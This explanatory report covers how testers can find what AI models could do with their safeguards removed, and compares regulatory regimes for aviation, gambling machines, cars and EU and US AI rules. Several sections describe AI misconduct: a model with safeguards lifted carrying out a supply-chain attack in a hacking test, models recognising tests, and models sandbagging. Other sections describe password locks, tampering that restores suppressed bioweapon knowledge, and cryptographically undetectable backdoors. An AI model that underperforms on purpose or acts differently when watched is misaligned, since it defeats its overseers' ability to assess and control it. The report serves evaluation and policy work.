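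The unlock was authorised, so nobody had bypassed a safeguard. The danger came from the model's own actions rather than from a malicious user. Attacks on software through its suppliers are among the prohibited uses that Fable's classifiers are meant to block, so a safeguard that Anthropic designed to stop criminals might also have restrained the model. With that block lifted, the institute needed another way to restrain it.

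The model's own judgement was not an adequate substitute. The model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when the testers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

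One incident can't show how often vetted users will have similar trouble, particularly since hacking tests encourage a model to attack. But this one happened to specialists who were watching for bad behaviour, and an ordinary company might have noticed it later. In its system card for version 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from very low to low. It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

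Testers could cut the internet connection whenever they lift the safeguards. They would then have to build realistic copies of the websites and software the model would otherwise use, which takes time, and the model may behave differently if it detects that they are copies.

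## Can an outsider tell what a system could do with its locks off?

The UK AI Security Institute could test Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards because Anthropic had agreed to lift them. Most outside testers get the same version of a product as customers, so their results depend on both what the product can do and what its safeguards allow.

Suppose two language models each give correct answers to 4% of dangerous questions. The first answers only 5% of the questions but gets 80% of those right. The second answers 80% and gets 5% of those right. If someone removes the guardrails and both models start answering 95% of the questions, the first will give correct answers to 76% of them and the second to about 5%. A regulator who sees only the original 4% can't tell which model would be dangerous to release with open weights.

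Dombrowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers of leading open-weight models typically ran their safety tests only on the finished version, with its refusals in place. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, published soon afterwards, was an exception.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Regulators traditionally test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Using the same schedule for every car makes the results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation to Volkswagen, the company's diesel software monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the software chose engine settings that kept nitrogen oxide emissions low. In normal driving, it chose settings that produced far higher emissions.

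Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They drove five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State. Their report did not name the models, but later slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), identify them and list the project's award as about $69,000.

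| Car | NOx on the five routes, compared with the US limit | NOx in California's certification laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, but about 10 times it on the hilly route | Not tested there |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Hills and traffic can raise emissions, but probably not by this much. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, and the BMW met the limit on most of the same kinds of route.

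The laboratory equipment had measured the Volkswagens correctly. Repeating the test more carefully would have given the same result, because the software would have used the same settings each time. Only a test that the software did not recognise could expose the difference.

The road measurements didn't reveal the cause, and Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that the EPA said the study had raised questions about Volkswagen's diesels. Regulators then pressed the company for more than a year before it admitted what the software did.

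These cars could also run cleaner on the road than the high figures showed. Bishop's *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group* found that the recalled cars emitted 83% less NOx on the road after repair, and 91% less if the repair was complete.

### Models that need a password

A tester who suspects that a language model has a hidden ability usually has no way to check. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves, training models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the password to measure how well a model could really do, then tried to recover that performance without it.

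Fine-tuning worked very well with good examples. On programming and mathematics problems, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a worked solution. Examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

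Poor examples worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their true ability, however many examples they saw. This is a serious problem for testing very capable systems, because nobody can write good examples for a model whose hidden ability exceeds that of every available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues also think this result weakens the conclusions of an evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic had used examples from an earlier Claude.

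A tester who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts and training rewards the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but it did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely solved anything.

One version of the method used 640 attempts per round for 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the first round produces about 64 good answers to learn from, but if only one in 100,000 succeeds, all 50 rounds will probably produce none.

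These locks may also have been unusually easy to open. Most of them came from brief fine-tuning, and the researchers made no special effort to make them hard to remove. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

### Tampering as a measuring tool

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes testing language models by altering their weights or internal activity. This is a harsher test than sending prompts, and it follows the same idea as designing a building to bear several times its expected load. The result might indicate how far future jailbreaks could get, even on a hosted model that users can't alter.

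They used eight unlearning methods to suppress dangerous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B and saved the model at several stages of each, which produced 65 versions. They attacked every version in 11 ways, five using prompts and six using tampering. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gets about 25%.

| Method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
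|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the model with circuit breakers knew almost nothing about the subject. Fine-tuning it for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples restored most of the original score. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but the model trained with it had trouble writing fluently.

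On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then tried prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 versions, but on the other five it would have understated what the secret attacks could do.

Some gentler kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, were more useful for predicting the success of prompt attacks than for setting a bound on it. Their success tended to rise and fall with that of the prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the success of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

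All 65 versions came from one small model, and many were successive stages of the same training run, so they provide less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, in which case the test overstates what a user could get with prompts. That error is on the safe side for a regulator, though a developer might reasonably object to it.

### Models that underperform in tests

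Researchers call it *sandbagging* when a model does worse on a test than it could. A developer could train a model to do this, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. A model might also do it without such training. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that hints in a prompt about the consequences of a test can be enough to lower a model's performance. The effect did not appear in programming tasks, where models wrote that they intended to fail but then produced correct code.

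In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could catch deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password. The other three hid nothing, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the testers. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They judged only one model correctly, and the only model they considered fit for release was one of the two with hidden abilities.

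With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, the testers got two out of five right. They could have done better with more time, because later analysis showed that training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

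A regulator who wants to find out how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because the score after training matters more than why the earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term remedy, but it has to use examples from the test in question. Training on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging did not work.

Psychologists test for faked memory loss by checking whether someone scores worse than guessing would. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, which suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that this test doesn't catch small language models told to underperform, because they favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding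 the correct answer.

Other detectors may also fail against a determined opponent. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a detector that catches one fixed case of sandbagging may miss a case adapted to evade it. Reinforcement learning isn't a reliable way to bring out hidden abilities either. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), models that reason in writing before they answer resisted it after researchers had trained them to underperform.

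### Triggers that no inspector can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some hidden behaviour cannot be found by any practical inspection, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company makes the model respond to a *trigger*, a slight change to an application that gets it approved, and sells the secret to applicants.

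One method works on any model. The dishonest company adds a component that overrides the model's answer whenever part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. An inspector who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to detect the component. An inspector with the weights might spot it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

The other construction is hidden even from an inspector with the weights. It applies to a simple kind of model that adds up many terms of the form

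w × cos(2π(g · x + b))

and answers yes or no according to whether the total is positive or negative. Here x is the input, w and b are numbers, and g is a list of random numbers that differs from term to term. A dishonest trainer picks a secret change k and draws each g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total changes sign too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

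The lists look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Telling them from truly random ones would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds even if the inspector also has the training data.

This second proof doesn't cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, while the weights of a trained model follow no known formula. A technique called indistinguishability obfuscation could in theory extend the result to language models but is still impractical. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), another method plants triggers in language models that inspectors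 can't set off, but it doesn't guarantee that the triggers stay hidden from inspectors who have the weights.

Both constructions also require someone to plant the trigger deliberately. They don't show that any product on sale contains one, or that a model could acquire one by accident.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some networks with many layers, where no inspection can reliably tell a model with a planted trigger from one without, however much computing power it uses. The first layer has to be random and stay fixed during training, which is unusual. The paper also notes a weakness in the lattice-based construction of 2022: an outsider can find equally effective changes to the input without knowing the secret.

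Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker can plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples, a defender can learn any trigger that ordinary training can learn from those examples. The defender needs the weights and must obtain as many labelled examples as the training used. The proof doesn't apply to a developer who writes the trigger directly into the weights.

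Neither result breaks the assumptions behind the 2022 proofs. The signature construction needs only *one-way functions*, calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, so if someone broke one signature scheme, an attacker could switch to another. The lattice-based proof relies on problems that also underlie new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A fast method for solving those problems would undermine the proof, but an attack on the problems that older encryption often relies on, such as factoring large numbers, would not affect it.

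### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product as delivered | How it responds to the inputs tried | Whether a low score comes from the gate or from a lack of ability |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model does when it isn't refusing | Abilities hidden in some other way |
| Permission to fine-tune | Most locked abilities, given good examples | Abilities for which nobody has good examples |
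| Full weights | The same, plus internal activity and the effects of any kind of tampering | Well-hidden triggers, and abilities that better methods might bring out |

Ordinary testing leaves open what a system could do with its locks off. A tester can find out from a version with the safeguards removed, but only if it is otherwise the same model. The tester usually has to take the developer's word for that, unless they have the weights and can compare the files directly.

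Full weights are also the riskiest thing for a developer to share, since a thief who copied them from the tester could run the model without any filters. Testers can get much of the benefit without them. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the most useful method was fine-tuning, which a developer can offer on its own servers.

A developer that will soon publish a model's weights has little reason to give outside testers less than full access. Casper and colleagues consider tampering tests necessary for judging the risks of such a release.

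### When testers find nothing

Sceptics point out that none of this can prove a capability is absent. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt or set of examples might still bring it out.

They are right about proof, but a failed search can still be strong evidence if the method has a good record. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and s the share of hidden abilities that the method normally finds. If the method finds nothing, and it never reports an ability that isn't there, the probability falls to

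p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden ability. If a test that would detect the ability 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If the test would detect it only 50% of the time, the chance falls to about 18%. Researchers can measure a test's detection rate on password-locked models, but the rate may be much lower for a model whose developer worked hard to defeat the test, or for one whose ability is hidden in a way nobody has thought to imitate.

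Regulators also need to know whether the people likely to misuse a product could unlock the capability, and rarely need proof that it is absent. If testers with the weights, expert help and a large budget can't unlock it, a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model probably can't either. That result is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because attackers have the same access as the testers and far more time.

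## What assurance regimes exist, and what do they check?

Knowing what a product could do with its locks off helps only if somebody has to look and can act on the answer. Regulators of aircraft, gambling machines and cars have dealt with locked functions for years, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to enforce rules for the most advanced AI models. The same four questions apply to each regime:

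- Must the maker declare the dormant capability?
- Does anyone test the strength of the gate?
- Does anyone review later changes?
- Who can enforce the rules?

### Deactivated code in aircraft

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because obsolete code started running again. The firm had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Its engineers later reused Power Peg's activation setting for a new function. They installed the new program on only seven of the eight servers, and on the eighth the setting started Power Peg. People authorized to change the setting, not attackers, had turned on a function they had forgotten about.

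NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* treats such code as a residual risk even when engineers believe nothing can reach it. Commercial aviation has detailed rules for it in DO-178C, an aircraft software standard published by the industry body RTCA in December 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software is safe. The standard ranks software from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety.

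*Deactivated code* is code that the maker included on purpose but that does not run in a particular aircraft. One program may serve several aircraft models, for instance, with some functions switched on only for airlines that order them. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard, explains what the maker has to do about it:

1. Identify the deactivated code in the plans it gives the regulator, and explain how it will keep the code from running by accident.
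2. Link the code to a written requirement, which shows that it is there intentionally.
3. Build a protection mechanism, and develop the deactivated code in the same way as the rest of the software.

Engineers also write tests from the requirements, run them and record which parts of the code ran. They must account for every part that didn't. If such a part serves no requirement, the standard classes it as extraneous, and the maker normally has to remove it. If it is deactivated code that some aircraft will use, the maker has to test it in the configuration that uses it. If it is deactivated code that no aircraft is meant to use, the maker has to show that it can't start by accident, and may then verify the code itself less thoroughly.

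The previous version of the standard was less clear about how good deactivated code had to be. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), some developers had applied the standard only to the mechanism that kept the code switched off. FAA engineers now have to make sure that the deactivated code complies too. A function that some aircraft will use must therefore meet the standard even if the lock on it is strong.

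DO-178C also limits what a good safety record can prove. A maker may cite years of trouble-free service as evidence, but it has to consider whether part of the code was deactivated during that time, because flying with a function switched off provides almost no evidence about whether the function is safe.

Airlines can change some software themselves, within limits that the maker and the regulator agree on before the first certification. The mechanism that enforces those limits has to meet the same assurance level as the software it protects. Larger changes need new evidence and often the FAA's approval. The agency can refuse to certify an aircraft and can ground a fleet.

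Even so, the FAA depends on makers to report what they find. Boeing's 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the airflow disagreed. By mistake, the software enabled this standard warning only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display, so it didn't work on about 80% of the fleet. A US House committee found that Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but didn't tell the FAA or most airlines until after a fatal crash in October 2018. Boeing had concluded that the missing warning did not affect safety.

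### Gambling machines

DO-178C mainly guards against accidents, whereas gambling regulators have to assume that a gambling machine's owner or technician may want to cheat. In Nevada and many other places, a laboratory tests a machine's software before the regulator approves it. The laboratory also records a *hash*, a short code computed from the software file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. An inspector on the casino floor can compute the hash of the installed software and compare it with the approved one.

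Checking software against a list of approved hashes catches unapproved versions that carry the maker's valid digital signature. An inspector with such a list would have rejected the driver that Nvidia released by mistake in 2021, which had a valid signature but which nobody had approved.

A matching hash proves only that the software hasn't changed since its approval, and approved software can be faulty. In 2009, two players won hundreds of thousands of dollars by exploiting a flaw in a popular line of video poker machines. The flaw worked only when an optional feature called Double Up was on, so the players asked casino staff to turn it on. The software had contained the flaw for about seven years and would have passed every hash check. Testing the machines with all options on might have revealed the flaw, although it appeared only after an unusual series of actions.

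The inspectors can also be a weak point. In the early 1990s, Ron Harris, an engineer at Nevada's gambling regulator, reportedly rigged his testing equipment so that it installed cheating software on the machines he inspected.

### UN rules for car software

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs *type approval* before it can sell a new type of car. An authority in one country checks the car against a set of UN regulations, and the other countries that apply those regulations accept the result.

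UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to manage cybersecurity risks, test their protections and watch for attacks on cars already on the road. Regulation 156 requires them to pass an audit of how they manage software updates and to be able to prove at any time which software version runs on which type of vehicle, as the software company itemis explains in *UNECE R156*. Regulation 171 sets requirements for driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises, including how they check that the driver is paying attention.

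Regulation 156 covers dormant capabilities almost explicitly. UNECE's *UN R156* defines a software update to include "a change of the configuration parameters", so a maker that remotely switches on a function has updated the car, even if all the code was already there. The maker must also assess whether an update enables any function that was absent or switched off when the authority approved the car. This duty applies when the maker switches a function on, and doesn't clearly require the maker to declare everything it has locked years earlier.

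### One remote activation under two systems

If Tesla wanted to activate its old rolling-stop function today in cars registered in the Netherlands, it would have to go through these steps:

1. Tesla would assess whether the change affected the car's type approval. It would, because it alters how the driver-assistance system behaves at junctions.
2. Tesla would apply to extend the approval. The authority would almost certainly refuse, because the function breaks traffic law.
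3. If the authority did agree, Tesla would give the software a new identification number and report that the number was authorised for cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, illustrates this step with a steering update.
4. Tesla would inform the owners and send the update. According to the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the car has to verify that the update is genuine, have enough power to install it and be able to recover if the installation fails.
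5. Inspectors could later read the identification number from the car at a routine roadworthiness test.

Tesla did not need permission to release FSD in the United States. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and no such standard covers software like FSD. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a function after its release and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The rolling-stop function had been available for 15 months when Tesla agreed to recall it.

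US law also does little to stop drivers from defeating safeguards. Carmakers, dealers and repair shops may not knowingly disable safety equipment that a federal standard requires, but this rule doesn't apply to owners. It doesn't cover attention warnings like Tesla's either, because no standard requires them.

The UN system reviews changes much better, but it is less clear that it tests whether a lock will hold. Regulation 155's list of threats includes malicious messages on a car's internal network. The devices that unlocked FSD reportedly worked by sending such messages, and owners used them in Europe too, though some of those cars may have been built before the regulation applied. An audit can confirm that a maker has considered a threat without showing that its defence works. The software number wouldn't expose the devices either, because they leave the approved software in place.

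Authorities are still working out who should check what. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Germany complained in March 2026 about a case in which one authority had certified a maker's management system and another had approved its vehicle. Germany said dividing the work made the rules harder to assess and enforce, and proposed that a single authority do both. Britain objected that the change would have "huge consequences" for makers that use several authorities. A separate proposal from May 2026 would add common rules on software identification to Regulation 171 and twelve other regulations.

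Approval before sale is no guarantee in any case, since European authorities had approved Volkswagen's diesels.

### The EU's rules for AI models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on those with *systemic risk*. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached or will reach that level.

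In its guidelines on the law, the European Commission (2025) explains that a developer can't avoid the extra duties by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe. The duties apply because of what the model can do, and the safeguards count only towards the developer's duty to reduce the risk. Aviation's approach to deactivated code is similar.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Developers who sign it give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, lists refusal training and opening access in stages among the safeguards they have to consider.

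The code also calls for safeguards that resist jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks well enough for the way the developer releases the model. Taken literally, this is very demanding for an open-weight model, because no defence that outsiders have tested stops a determined attacker from restoring harmful behaviour. The developer would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, or show that the model is acceptably safe without its guardrails, as OpenAI tried with gpt-oss.

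The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires developers to keep their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage these risks, up to date. They must review it at least every 12 months, and sooner if their safeguards have become much less effective. When they change it, they must record what they changed and why, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days. The record covers only changes to the framework, so a small edit to a chatbot's instructions, like those that altered Grok in 2025, might never appear in it.

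The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but its rules for general-purpose models remain in force unchanged. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It postponed the duties for many "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, and for others to August 2028. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules on 2 August 2026, as planned. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

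The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with technical discussions.

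Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030. Even with enough staff, the office could recall only a hosted model, not weights that people had already downloaded.

### Who is responsible for a stripped model?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model, for example by stripping its guardrails and publishing the result, takes on the duties of its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computing that went into training the original model.

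Removing guardrails takes far less than that. Training needs about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 50,000 tokens, or 100 examples of 500 tokens each, therefore takes about

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 50,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the model on about 8 trillion tokens instead of 50,000, roughly 160 million times as many. Abliteration involves no training.

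The guidelines include a fallback threshold for people who don't know how much computing the original model took. It is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other models. Even the lower threshold is more than a million times what the fine-tuning in this example needs.

The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly. That makes sense for new abilities, because teaching a model a lot of new material takes a lot of computing, but not for refusals, because removing them unlocks what the model already knows.

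A regulator could still argue that stripping a model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much computing it takes, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines aren't legally binding. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, and says that most fine-tuning won't qualify. The AI Act's definition of a provider concerns models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it may exclude hobbyists who share their work for free.

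Lowering the threshold would be a poor solution, because a limit low enough to catch guardrail removal would also catch nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model for harmless purposes. A rule aimed at publishing models with their safeguards deliberately removed would be better targeted, but hard to apply to anonymous accounts.

For now, the original developer is mainly responsible. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. But a developer can easily foresee that somebody will strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few dollars, so the AI Office would do the most good by looking at how developers assess that risk before they publish the weights.

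### Voluntary rules in the United States

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review for powerful AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

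The order says explicitly that this review is not a mandatory licence. The review covers only cyber capabilities, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model's safeguards or recheck the model after an update. A developer that skips it faces no penalty under the order. Ten days later, export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline, which shows that the government can act against a hosted model, but it did so under rules written for a different purpose.

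The leading developers also have their own safety frameworks, which specify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Some developers test for these capabilities with the refusals removed, which is more than an American carmaker has to do for a locked function. But the same company writes the framework, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can also relax the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

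A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave such frameworks some legal force. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and publicly explain any significant change within 30 days, but a company may still choose a weak framework.

### What AI could borrow from aviation

A regulator could apply aviation's approach to deactivated code to AI models. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to declare the dangerous capabilities it had found when testing the model with refusals removed. A year of safe use with the guardrails on would not count as evidence that the model was safe without them. After any change that could affect a guardrail, the developer would have to retest that guardrail, much as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons. The regulator would see the evidence before release instead of investigating afterwards.

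The usual objection to applying DO-178C to trained models is that the standard relies on tracing code to requirements, and trained behaviour can't be traced in this way. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes how engineers break system requirements down into more detailed ones, turn those into source code, and compile it. An inspector can then trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains it. Nobody can do this for the weights in a 70-billion-weight model. By the standard's definition, most of a language model's knowledge about viruses would be extraneous, because nobody wrote a requirement for it.

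The coverage check also fails for many language models. Every weight in them contributes to every answer, so a record of which parts ran during testing does not show which behaviours the tests covered.

Aviation regulators have the same problem with machine learning. Draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency puts more weight on the quality of the training data and on precisely describing the conditions in which the system will work. This could suit software that recognises runways, but a chatbot that answers questions on any subject isn't limited to a defined set of conditions.

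The objection rules out certifying a language model line by line, but not the rest of the proposal. A developer can declare what its tests found, and repeat the tests after a change, without knowing which weights produce which behaviour. The regulator would be less certain than in aviation, because a test can miss a capability that nobody thought to look for.

DO-178C requires evidence that deactivated code won't run by accident, but many people try to unlock AI models on purpose. Gambling regulation fits that situation better, because regulators expect cheating and inspect machines that are in use. An inspector could similarly compare hashes to confirm that a hosted model is running with the weights and filters that testers examined. A hash would also reveal changes to a copy of an open-weight model, but the person running it has no duty to let anyone check.

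| Regime | Must the maker declare the dormant capability? | Does anyone test the gate? | Does anyone review later changes? | Who can enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software (DO-178C) | Yes, in its plans | Yes, against accidental activation | Yes | The FAA, which can refuse certification or ground aircraft |
| Gambling machines | Yes, as part of the software it submits | A laboratory tests the software, and inspectors check that it is unchanged | Yes | The gambling regulator |
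| UN car regulations | When an update enables it | The maker tests, and an authority audits | Yes, if the change affects the approval | The approval authority |
| US car rules | No | Not routinely | Only after release | NHTSA, through recalls and fines |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for the most advanced models | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | The AI Office, though it can't recall downloaded weights |
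| Developers' own frameworks | As far as the framework says | Usually the developer | The developer | Mostly nobody outside the company, except under laws such as California's |
| US order of June 2026 | No, and the voluntary review covers only cyber capabilities | Not required | Not required | Nobody |
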